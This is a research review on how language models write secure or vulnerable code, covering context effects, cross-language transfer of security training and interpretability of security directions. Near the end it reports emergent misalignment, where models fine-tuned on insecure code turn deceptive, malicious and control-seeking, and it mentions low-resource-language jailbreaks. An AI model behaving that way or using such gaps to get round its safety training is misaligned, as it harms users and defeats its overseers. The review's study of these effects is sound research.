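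Experiments that hold the task fixed and change what the model sees give stronger evidence about causes. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks in seven languages from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They removed the vulnerable code, described what it should do without mentioning security, and asked models to write the missing code. They varied which other parts of the project the model could see, and ran functional and exploit tests on the generated code.

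One task is to read the dimensions of a GIF image. The vulnerable version divides by zero if the width is zero. The same project's code for other image formats checks for such images and rejects them. When GPT-5.4 saw other code from the project but none of these checks, its program failed the exploit test in every run. When it saw the check for the Targa format, it copied the check and passed in every run.

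Across all tasks and six models, the func-sec rate was 12.6% when the model saw only the file it was editing. It rose to 24.8% when the model also saw the project's relevant safeguards and the code along the attack path. In tests with three of the models, removing a safe function from this larger context lowered the rate by 8.1 points. Replacing the removed function with irrelevant code of the same length made little difference, so the loss came from the missing content. Most of the affected programs still worked but became exploitable. Some stopped working, because a safe function also shows the model how to do the task.

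One insecure example did almost as much harm. It raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still visible. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points.

Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend placing a secure function in the prompt. This helps, but 37.5% of programs worked and were exploitable even when the models could see the relevant safeguards. Models often left a safeguard unused or used it wrongly. In a task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, none of the 18 programs was secure when the models saw only the file they were editing. Twelve were secure when the models could see the required permission check, but four others checked the permission only after processing the request.

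A model can skip a separate check like this and still have a working program, but the Python token library stops the program if the safe argument is missing. This may be why a mandatory argument works so much better than an optional safeguard.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in C and C++. The study tested five coding agents, which are code models that can open files and run commands on their own. In each of 20 tasks from real projects, an agent had to fill in missing code. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. All five agents wrote secure code less often in the version without the check, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The code only had to build and withstand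 the attack, so some of the code counted as secure may not have worked properly.

The effect was smaller when the same researchers asked three of the agents to write complete web backends in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust. The agents could look at other applications in the same project but didn't need them. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the func-sec rate by 3.4 points on average compared with having no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little difference. The agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

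As with the insecure comments, the agents often wrote vulnerable code even though they could recognize the flaw. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Telling agents to be careful with existing code reduced the harm from insecure examples but didn't eliminate it.

These results suggest that some of the language differences in CWEval may come partly from its prompts rather than from the languages. Path traversal is one of the two weaknesses responsible for C's lower results, and the C prompt for archive extraction contains an example without a path check. The Python prompt for the YAML task imports an unsafe loader. C and Python might have scored better with different prompts.

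Examples didn't make a difference in every experiment. *SoK* (2025) took 200 functions with known vulnerabilities, showed models either the vulnerable or the repaired version, and asked them to write similar code. Models that saw the repaired version reproduced the vulnerabilities as often as models that saw the vulnerable one. Most security patches are short, so the models may have missed the repairs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the examples that Sun and colleagues edited could also differ by as little as one check. Their agents were newer, though, and had to study the surrounding project to complete the C and C++ tasks.

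There is less evidence about library defaults than about examples. BaxBench's frameworks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a default. A better experiment would change only one default. In the YAML task, for instance, researchers could replace the unsafe import in the prompt with a safe one and see whether the models write different code. Or they could keep the prompt and make the library itself safe. The models would then write the same programs as before, but nearly all of them would pass the exploit test. Santos de Moura and colleagues left CWEval's prompts unchanged, so the closest they came to either experiment was comparing Python with JavaScript.

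## Does security training in one language improve code in others?

In 2023 Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published SVEN, an early method for training code models to write secure code. Its training examples were in C, C++ and Python, according to *SecCoder* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024). *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) followed with SafeCoder, which added examples in JavaScript, Ruby, Go and Java.

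After SafeCoder training, six small models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after ordinary training. But these results provide little evidence about transfer between languages, because Jingxuan He and colleagues wrote their new test scenarios to match the combinations of weakness and language in the training data. If a model wrote more secure Ruby, the cause could have been the Ruby examples or the Python ones.

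Later experiments limited security training to one language, or to C and C++ together, and tested the models in others. They suggest that security habits do transfer, but usually only in part. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because the tests are small and some of the published figures can't be right.

### Training in Python

The most informative experiment is by Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*. It concerns reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. SecPI trains them to look for flaws without a reminder, in three steps:

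1. **Choosing the problems.** Wang and colleagues took a tenth of KodCode-V1, a collection of about 487,000 programming problems, and had a small OpenAI model pick out those where a plausible solution could contain a security flaw. This left 1,327 problems, most of them easy and all with solutions in Python. Path traversal was one of the most common risks.
2. **Writing the reasoning.** A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, acted as the teacher and solved each problem once. Its prompt told it to list the CWEs that might apply, write working code, and then make sure that the code contained none of them. The prompt did not name the weaknesses, so the teacher had to find them itself.
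3. **Dropping the prompt.** Wang and colleagues then trained each model on the plain problem followed by the teacher's reasoning and code. The security instruction was gone, so the model learned to reason about security in response to an ordinary request.

The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested four models on CWEval, with five attempts per task and no mention of security in the prompt. All four produced working, secure code more often in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, which were not part of their security training. The first two columns below show the published gains in the func-sec rate, in percentage points. The last two show estimates derived from those gains.

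| Model | Gain outside Python | Gain in all five languages | Estimated gain in Python | Estimated transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 5.3 | 7.2 | 15 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 6.1 | 7.5 | 13 | 0.5 |
| Llama 70B-D | 4.5 | 8.4 | 24 | 0.2 |

The gain in Python can be estimated because the gain over the whole benchmark is an average of the gains in Python and in other languages. Wang and colleagues left out one Python task whose test kept crashing, so CWEval had 24 tasks in Python and 94 in other languages. Qwen 32B-D gained 7.2 points overall and 5.3 outside Python. If every task counts equally, its gain in Python is (118 × 7.2 − 94 × 5.3) ÷ 24, or about 15 points.

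Three of the models therefore show partial transfer, with other languages gaining between a fifth and a half as much as Python. QwQ seems to show full transfer, but its two published gains are identical, and the figure for the whole benchmark may have been copied into the wrong place. QwQ's secure ratio rose by 31.0 points outside Python and 30.0 points overall, so at least that figure isn't a copy. Full transfer is possible for QwQ, but the other three models are a safer guide to what to expect.

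These ratios are rough because a gain of 4.5 points over 94 tasks is about four tasks, and a single Python task changes the Python score by about 4 points. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, since all four models improved.

### Safer programs, but fewer that work

Transfer looks nearly complete in every model when measured by the secure ratio. The ratio rose by 31.0, 19.2, 23.7 and 18.5 points outside Python, and by 30.0, 21.8, 21.7 and 18.9 points over the whole benchmark, with the models listed in the same order as in the table.

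The two rates give different results partly because the training led the models to write more broken programs. Dividing the func-sec rate by the secure ratio gives the share of programs that work. This share fell from about 84% to 71% for QwQ and by 5 to 11 points for the other three models. Wang and colleagues describe the loss of general coding ability as slight, but they base this on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems unrelated to security. On that benchmark, two models lost about 7 points and the other two gained slightly.

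Training can raise the secure ratio just by breaking programs, if the broken ones were mostly insecure, but this can't account for most of QwQ's gain. Before training, about 48 of every 100 programs worked and were secure, and another 36 worked but were vulnerable. If training had only broken 13 of the vulnerable ones, the secure ratio would have risen from 57.5% to about 68%, but it rose to 87.5%.

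The models therefore learned to avoid security flaws even in languages outside the training data. But developers would benefit less in those languages than the secure ratio suggests, either because the training broke more programs there or because fewer programs worked before it.

One of QwQ's C programs shows what can carry over. The task is to build a welcome message for a web page from a user's name. Simplified, the code changed like this:

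```c
// before training: the name goes straight into the page
snprintf(msg, size, "Welcome, %s!", username);

// after training: the model first writes a loop that replaces
// &, <, >, " and ' with harmless codes
snprintf(msg, size, "Welcome, %s!", escaped);
```

In its reasoning, the trained model first worked out the buffer size, then returned to the task description, picked out that the message was for a web page, and identified cross-site scripting. C has no ready-made escaping function, so a model that had only memorized Python's escaping call could not have written this program. But Wang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

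### How much of it was new to the models?

QwQ could already write most of this secure code. When Wang and colleagues gave the untrained model the teacher's instruction, its func-sec rate on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 60.7%, close to the 62.2% it reached after training without the instruction. A shorter reminder to write secure code raised it only to 54.1%.

The training made QwQ reason about security by default. Its reasoning contained a security-related word on 46% of CWEval tasks before the training and on all of them afterwards. Words related to the task's actual weakness also became more common, rising from 15% to 52%. QwQ's func-sec rate rose by 8.6 points even when it was trained on its own reasoning instead of a stronger model's.

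Wang and colleagues repeated the process with KodCode problems that had no apparent security risk, which was the closest they came to a control copy trained on ordinary code. QwQ's secure ratio still rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for the original problems, and its func-sec rate rose by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0. With competition-style problems that need no outside libraries, the secure ratio rose by only 7.5 points and the func-sec rate fell by 2.3.

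The teacher had the security instruction in all these versions, so none of them is a full control. Still, the results suggest that practice at checking for flaws matters more to the secure ratio than seeing the right Python fix for each flaw, which would help explain why the gains reached C and Go.

### Two less reliable tests of SecPI

Wang and colleagues also trained QwQ on one group of weaknesses and tested it on another. In one direction, they trained it on injection flaws and tested it on memory safety. CWEval's 11 tasks on memory errors are all in C, so the model probably had to apply what it had learned to a new weakness and a new language at once.

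The published results of this test contain an error. They list QwQ with a func-sec rate of 73.3% and a secure ratio of 51.3% on memory safety after the injection training, but the func-sec rate can never exceed the secure ratio. The results for the opposite direction have the same problem, with a func-sec rate of 89.3% and a secure ratio of 68.8%.

The two final scores may have been swapped, but not the gains. In that case, QwQ would have started with a func-sec rate of 42.4% and a secure ratio of 47.3% on memory safety, which is plausible given its overall scores. The func-sec gain would then be 8.9 points, although the paper's abstract gives 9.9. The result is promising but needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

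On BaxBench, the test with complete web backends, QwQ's func-sec rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0%, and the other models' rates rose by about 2 points. Their secure ratios rose more, by 17 to 34 points. One trained model wrote a Go logging service that rejected any message with a line break, which prevents log injection.

This isn't a clean test of transfer from Python, however. The original models could hardly complete BaxBench tasks, so Wang and colleagues first trained them to write backends. They combined 484 specifications with all 14 BaxBench frameworks, which gave 6,776 tasks in six languages, and kept solutions that passed functional tests. (Elsewhere they write that none of the models had any training for the BaxBench format, which contradicts this.)

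The gains are measured from this new starting point, so the extra practice doesn't inflate them directly. But the models had just practised in every language of the test, and a model without that practice might transfer less of its security training to other languages. The results also combine all the frameworks, including the four for Python.

### Training in C and C++

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer in the opposite direction. Its method, Tree-like Self-Play, concentrates on the few places in a program where one choice makes it safe or unsafe. For example, when a C program copies text, `strcpy` copies all of it even if there isn't enough room, while `strncpy` takes a limit.

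The training starts from repaired C and C++ functions in open-source projects. A language model marks the places where a programmer could have introduced a flaw. At each one, the model in training continues the program in its own way, and the method treats its version as worse than the repaired original. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

**loss = log(1 + e^−(s − o))**

*s* measures how much more likely the model has become to write the secure original since the previous round, and *o* measures the same for the model's own version, both on a logarithmic scale. At the start of a round both are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If *s* exceeds *o* by 2, the loss falls to about 0.13. After each round, the trained model writes new continuations for the next one, so it keeps learning from its current mistakes.

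ProSec, a method from 2024, also trains models to prefer secure code. Chen and colleagues say it generates scenarios likely to provoke errors and builds pairs of good and bad answers for them. Their own method instead takes the bad answers from the model as it is being trained.

Chen and colleagues trained three models only on C and C++, then asked them for programs in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce secure code, and with a version of self-play that doesn't mark the risky places. The figures are total flaws across all four languages.

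| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 |

Taken at face value, these effects are large. Tree-like Self-Play removed 46% of the flaws in one Qwen model's code and 56% in the other's, in languages that the security training did not cover.

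But CodeLlama's results are suspicious. In a separate test in C and C++, Chen and colleagues report 115 flaws before training, 103 after plain self-play and 94 after Tree-like Self-Play. The table for the other four languages gives exactly the same counts. All three are unlikely to match by coincidence, so at least one set of CodeLlama figures is probably in the wrong place. If the same mistake affected the Qwen rows, the table would contain no evidence of transfer.

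Even if the Qwen figures are right, a single total for four languages doesn't show whether code improved in each one. All of the improvement could have come from JavaScript, for example, while Ruby stayed the same. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they identified these flaws with the static analyser CodeQL, as in their Python test, or with a language model as the judge, as for C and C++. Either method would distort the total if it missed more flaws in Ruby than in Python.

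The count also doesn't require a program to work. Chen and colleagues did test general coding ability on HumanEval, a set of basic Python problems, and both Qwen models improved after Tree-like Self-Play. Widespread broken code therefore probably doesn't explain the fall in flaws, though a model can solve small exercises and still fail to write the kind of program that has security risks.

### Reinforcement learning

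*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for different languages. Its method, SRCode, first trains a model to find and repair flaws, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the programs it writes. A teacher model picks out the parts of each program that make it secure, and those parts earn an extra reward. A vulnerability lowers the reward for the whole program.

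On CWEval, SRCode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's func-sec rate from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++, and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. The training examples came from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities, and the study is mainly about C and C++. The transfer ratio to Python would be 9.2 ÷ 9.6, or nearly 1, if all the examples were in those two languages. But any Python examples could account for some of the Python gain, which would make the ratio a poor measure of transfer.

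The samples are also small. CWEval has 52 tasks in C and C++, and the gain in those languages is equivalent to five tasks. The gain in Python is equivalent to about two. The first stage of training, without reinforcement learning, produced smaller gains in Python than in C and C++ for all three models Quan and colleagues tried. For CodeLlama, the gains were 8.7 points in Python and 13.4 in C and C++.

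Reinforcement learning with a conventional reward for the whole program did less well. Qwen's func-sec rate fell by 2 points in C and C++ and rose by less than 1 point in Python. So rewarding security doesn't guarantee an improvement, even in the languages the study targets.

PurpCode (2025) was also trained with reinforcement learning, on 78,000 samples about coding security, according to Wang and colleagues. In Quan and colleagues' tests, it scored 52.0% in Python but only 25.0% in C and C++. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller model with no special security training, scored 45.0% in Python and 28.9% in C and C++. Because the two models differ in size as well as training, the comparison can't establish whether PurpCode's training helped in Python but not in C and C++.

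### When security training makes things worse

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on secure C and C++ code made two Qwen models write less secure code in the other four languages. Flaws in those languages rose from 106 to 140 in the larger model and from 93 to 107 in the smaller one.

One possible explanation is that the models wrote more complete programs. The larger model's HumanEval score rose from 51.6% to 74.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and a program that does more has more places where flaws can occur. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the smaller model had more flaws after plain self-play than after ordinary fine-tuning (130 against 107) but a lower HumanEval score.

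Chen and colleagues also tested the models on weaknesses missing from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of flaws from 30 to 58 in the larger Qwen model and from 37 to 56 in the smaller one, but lowered it from 64 to 50 in CodeLlama. Fine-tuning on secure examples may therefore make some models worse at handling languages or weaknesses that the examples leave out.

SafeCoder had a milder version of the same problem. Jingxuan He and colleagues tested four SafeCoder models on 15 Python scenarios with weaknesses not covered in training. Mistral-7B improved by 9.7 points, but StarCoder-1B fell by 4.0, and the other two changed by about a point or less. Python was the most common language in the SafeCoder examples, so knowing the language well wasn't enough for the security habit to carry over to new weaknesses.

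In another comparison, He and colleagues trained models on only the SVEN examples, which are in C, C++ and Python. Of their 60 test scenarios, 28 were in JavaScript, Ruby, Java or Go. Phi-2 wrote secure code 69.2% of the time, no better than its 69.9% without security training. StarCoder-1B improved from 62.9% to 74.1%. Both models exceeded 90% when trained on the full SafeCoder data, which included the other languages.

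Phi-2's apparent failure to transfer may not have been mainly due to the change of language. The smaller dataset lacked many of the tested weaknesses as well as four of the languages, and He et al. report that models trained on it did badly on the missing weaknesses.

A model's security score can also rise while it writes fewer programs that are both secure and working. Quan and colleagues found that after SafeCoder training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 75.9% to 87.2% on CodeLMSec, which scores only security. On CWEval, where programs must also work, the same model's func-sec rate fell from 28.9% to 19.2% in C and C++ and from 45.0% to 43.5% in Python. SafeCoder trains in all of these languages, so this isn't a case of harmful transfer, but Chen and colleagues' counts of flaws could miss a similar loss.

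### Borrowing guidance instead of training

A model's prompt can also include security advice drawn from code in another language. In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) built a library of such advice from 704 repaired vulnerabilities, 372 in Python and 332 in C or C++. They used GPT-4o to condense the cases for each type of weakness into short guidelines, and they cut the code examples from about 90 lines to 17 by removing code unrelated to the flaw.

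Some of this advice, such as using parameterised queries for SQL, applies in almost any language, while some is specific to one, such as replacing Python's `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`. For each request, the model writes a draft and describes what might be wrong with it. The system uses the draft and description to look up suitable guidelines and a secure example, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write the program again.

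Shi and Zhang tested this on CWEval tasks in Go and JavaScript, for which the library had no examples. These are the func-sec rates without and with the guidance, in percent:

| Model | Python, C and C++ | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.8 → 43.7 (+6.9) | 22.8 → 28.1 (+5.3) | 50.7 → 56.5 (+5.8) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 → 56.4 (+4.9) | 33.3 → 38.6 (+5.3) | 58.0 → 62.3 (+4.3) |
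| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8 → 65.4 (+12.6) | 35.1 → 56.1 (+21.1) | 44.9 → 60.9 (+15.9) |

All six gains outside the library's languages are positive. Dividing each by the same model's gain in Python, C and C++ gives transfer ratios of about 0.8 to 1.7, higher than most of the SecPI estimates.

Again, the percentages come from few programs. They are consistent with three attempts at each of CWEval's 19 Go tasks and 23 JavaScript tasks. If so, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini gained only three or four successes in each language. DeepSeek-V3 gained more, with 12 extra successes in 57 attempts in Go and 11 in 69 in JavaScript. But it started with a lower JavaScript score than the much smaller Qwen model, so it had unusual room to improve.

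It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the advice itself. The Go and JavaScript test compares the guidance only with a prompt that has none, so a short reminder to write secure code might have worked as well. Testing a third prompt with only that reminder would show whether the lessons from Python and C add anything.

In the library's own languages, the content of the guidance matters. On CodeGuard+, a benchmark with tasks in Python and C/C++, three models scored 10 to 11 points lower when Shi and Zhang gave them raw cases instead of the condensed advice. With the raw cases, two of the three did worse than with no guidance.

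The guidance also helped less with unfamiliar weaknesses. Across five models on CodeGuard+, it raised the func-sec rate by an average of 8.7 points for weaknesses in the library and 3.9 points for others. The benefit was less than half as large for new weaknesses, but it seems to have shrunk little in Go or JavaScript. These comparisons use different benchmarks, but SafeCoder also failed on new weaknesses in Python, which suggests that security habits may transfer less well to new kinds of flaws than to new languages.

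## Why would training in one language affect another?

Security training in one language often improves code in others, but the experiments that found this don't show why. There are at least three possible explanations, and they predict different limits to the improvement.

| Explanation | What the training changes | Where code should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representations | How the model internally handles a concept, such as untrusted input, that many languages have in common | Languages that the model represents much like the trained one |
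| Elicitation | Whether the model looks for a risk it could already fix | Languages whose libraries the model knows well |
| Disposition | How careful the model is in general | Every language, and perhaps tasks outside coding |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For instance, a model that learns from Python to look for risks may need a concept of risk that also applies in Go.

### What languages share inside a model

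Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Researchers can set a neuron's output to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, switched off neurons in two models and measured the effect across five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 315 neurons specific to Go cut the share of Go problems the model could solve within three attempts from 35% to 4%, while its Python score barely changed. Switching off a larger set of neurons that matter in every language left both models unable to solve any problems. But switching off the same number of random neurons also cut most scores by more than half, which means much of that damage wasn't specific to the chosen set.

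The overlap between two languages depends on the model. Llama's JavaScript score fell from 41% to 9% without its Python neurons, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fell only from 98% to 97%. Training in Python might therefore affect JavaScript much more in one model than in another.

Yin and colleagues also gave the models the same programs in different languages and compared the activations. The activations were most similar in the middle layers (roughly layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama). The early and late layers held more of each language's syntax.

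In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted activations from before the last layer into words to see what models were about to write. Rust uses two dots for a range, but when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, its intermediate layers produced words such as "range" and "until", which belong to English or to other programming languages.

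*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent Python and Rust constructs in two models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. One model shared neurons between the languages for six of the pairs and the other for all seven, though the overlap was almost twice as large in DeepSeek-Coder. However, constructs such as loops and imports are very different from security concepts, and a model could share representations of them while learning about vulnerabilities separately in each language.

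### A common direction for security

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested whether models represent security itself in common. They showed each model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, and recorded the activations when the answer was the secure version and when it was the insecure one. Averaging over many pairs gives a direction for security:

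**v = average activation for secure answers − average activation for insecure answers**

They calculated *v* separately from Python, C++ and Java programs and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five models, the similarity was 0.85 to 0.95 between Python and C++, and 0.58 to 0.88 between Python and Java. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

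The question format doesn't explain the similarity, because the Python security direction was much less similar to a direction for correct code (0.02 to 0.44). But all the security examples came from one synthetic dataset. If its secure programs tend to be longer or contain more checks in every language, the shared direction may partly represent those features.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see what the model writes. Wendlinger and colleagues added the Python direction to one layer while the models worked on CWEval:

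**new activation = old activation + α × v**

Here α sets the strength, and they used 1. The func-sec rate rose in all four models they tested:

| Model | Without the Python direction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 18.9% |

These scores combine all five CWEval languages, including Python. About a fifth of the tasks are in Python, so a 5-point gain in Python alone could account for all of CodeLlama's improvement. Llama's improvement would require a Python gain of roughly 15 points, which makes some improvement in other languages more likely. Separate scores for each language would show whether the other languages improved.

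The location of the signal also fits the idea of a shared concept. In Llama, adding the direction had the most effect at layers 13 to 15, within the range where Yin and colleagues found that the model represents the same program most similarly across languages. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, looked for the difference between secure and vulnerable Python in the same model. It was easiest to detect in layers 9 to 11 for four of five weaknesses, including path traversal and cross-site scripting. For failures to check a server's security certificate, it was easiest to detect in the last layer, where the model is closer to producing the exact text. That habit may depend more on particular calls and so transfer less, but results from Python alone can't show whether it does.

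Yan and Yao also give a reason not to rely too much on similar directions. They ranked attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, first by how well each head's activations distinguished secure code from vulnerable code, and then by how much switching off that head alone changed the model's preference for the secure version. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of at most 0.072, positive or negative. Adjusting the heads that affected the model's preference reduced vulnerabilities by an average of 14.6 points more than adjusting the heads that best distinguished secure from vulnerable code.

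A model could therefore represent a flaw similarly in Python and Java but use different components to control what it writes in each. The best test would be to switch off the attention heads that make its Python code secure and see whether its Java code becomes less secure too.

### Looking for a risk the model can already fix

Training has to accomplish less when it elicits a skill the model already has. If a model can write a parameterised query in PHP, practice in Python only has to make it look for SQL injection.

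In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to get this effect without training. One model names the weaknesses that might arise in a task. The system looks these up in a CWE catalogue and adds their descriptions and general remedies to the prompt for the model that writes the code. On CyberNative, a set of prompts likely to produce flaws, 91.2% of the code was safe, compared with 33.9% after a general instruction to write secure code.

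The content of the warning mattered. Warning about random weaknesses gave a rate of only 44.2%, while listing the names and numbers of the relevant ones, without descriptions or remedies, gave 88.0%. A name such as "SQL injection" contains no code in any language, so the models must have supplied most of the fixes themselves. On CWEval, which also requires programs to work, the full method raised the average func-sec rate from 49.7% to 69.6%.

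SecPI, the Python-only training described earlier, seems to work in a similar way. Wang and colleagues tried telling the teacher model which weakness each task involved. This information helped an untrained model more than any other prompt they tested, but it made the teacher's reasoning much worse as training material. The reasoning took the weakness as given and didn't include a search for it, so the student had no search to learn from.

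SecPI's benefit may not come entirely from eliciting what the model already knows. QwQ gained about 5 points more from training on a stronger teacher's reasoning than on its own. The extra gain could come from new knowledge or just from better examples of how to search.

If elicitation is the main cause, a simple measurement before training should predict how far each language improves. In this invented example, all the figures are secure ratios:

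| Language | Ordinary request | Request that names the risk | Prediction after Python training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 40% | 70% | Up to about 70% |
| Rust | 40% | 45% | Up to about 45% |

The model is equally insecure in Python and Rust by default, but in Rust it usually can't write the fix even when it knows what to fix. Training it to look for the risk would therefore do little to make its Rust code more secure. If the share of secure Rust code rose to 70% after training in Python, elicitation couldn't explain the increase.

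BaxBench already provides some evidence of such a limit. Its tests found that o1 did worse in some frameworks than in others even when the prompt named the likely vulnerabilities.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a flaw that persisted even when models could recognize it. A typical example is this line of C:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If `n` is large enough, the multiplication can exceed the largest number its format can hold and wrap around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory, which can lead to a buffer overflow. Blain and Noiseux gave five models 50 prompts covering several areas of security, with an instruction that included guarding against this kind of overflow. The instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation flaws hardly changed.

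When the models reviewed their own vulnerable programs, they identified the flaw in 70 of 89. All the programs were vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analyser they used, and the analyser may flag a missing check in programs where `n` could never become large. Still, if the result is right, a model can keep writing a flaw that it can recognize and has been warned about.

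Python training would be especially unlikely to fix a model's failure to check for integer overflow. Python's ordinary integers grow as needed, so Python programmers seldom have to write that check.

### A general change in disposition

Fine-tuning on code can also change a model's behaviour far outside coding. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the request didn't ask for it. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

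Control models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did those trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose. The vulnerable code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change. The apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered, since adding a flaw to someone's program without telling them differs from demonstrating one in a lesson.

If training on insecure code can make a model generally malicious, training on secure Python might make it generally careful, including in Ruby. But Betley and colleagues mainly found changes in conversations outside coding, which doesn't establish what happens in another programming language. Their secure-code control doesn't show a general gain in carefulness either. The effect may also be stronger in the harmful direction, since Wendlinger and colleagues found it easier to push a model towards choosing vulnerable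 code than towards secure code.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar directions for misalignment in separately trained models and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. That would fit a general disposition that fine-tuning on many kinds of bad example can strengthen. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training. If so, the effect would give little reason to expect secure code to make a model more careful.

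Even when training changes a model's behaviour broadly, the new behaviour still depends somewhat on the training examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

Transfer can also depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was first trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. But when the system prompt resembled the original coding task, misalignment returned on two of the eight test questions, though most individual answers were still fine. A security habit learned in Python might likewise appear mainly in requests that resemble the Python training, and a test in a single language would miss this.

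A general disposition toward careful or careless coding also fits poorly with some of the evidence. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested seemed to copy particular mistakes from a project rather than become careless overall. That experiment changed the surrounding code and not the model. But fine-tuning has also had uneven effects across different weaknesses, which we wouldn't expect if it simply made models more careful.

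### Safety training in human languages

Safety training has a similar problem across human languages. Developers mostly use English when they train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models don't always refuse the same requests in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, lists an early paper whose title gives its finding: *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*. A low-resource language has little training data, and a jailbreak is a way around a model's safety training.

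*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests a reason. It compared a model's activations for harmful requests in English and in languages with less data. Within a language, direct translations and versions adapted to local culture produced very similar activations, but both were only weakly connected to the model's representation of harm in English. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show how often current models comply with such requests.

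Human languages are an imperfect comparison for programming languages. A refusal in any human language needs only a few words, while a secure program needs the right call from the right library. Requests for Ruby code are often in English, though, so the model doesn't have to recognize the risk in an unfamiliar human language. This should help it notice the risk, but not write the fix in Ruby.

### Coding skill often fails to carry over

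If learning to solve problems in Python doesn't make a model better at Go, security training may not transfer between languages either. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding skill transfers by training Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on competition problems in one language at a time, then testing it in Go, PHP and Ruby.

Training in the tested language consistently improved the results. Training in another language, averaged over ten languages, helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Python was one of the ten, so the average doesn't show the effect of Python alone.

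*Agnostics* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning in Lua. These are the percentages of problems it solved on one attempt:

| Language | Before | After training in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11.0 | 23.0 |
| Python | 34.3 | 33.0 |
| Julia | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| R | 10.0 | 3.0 |

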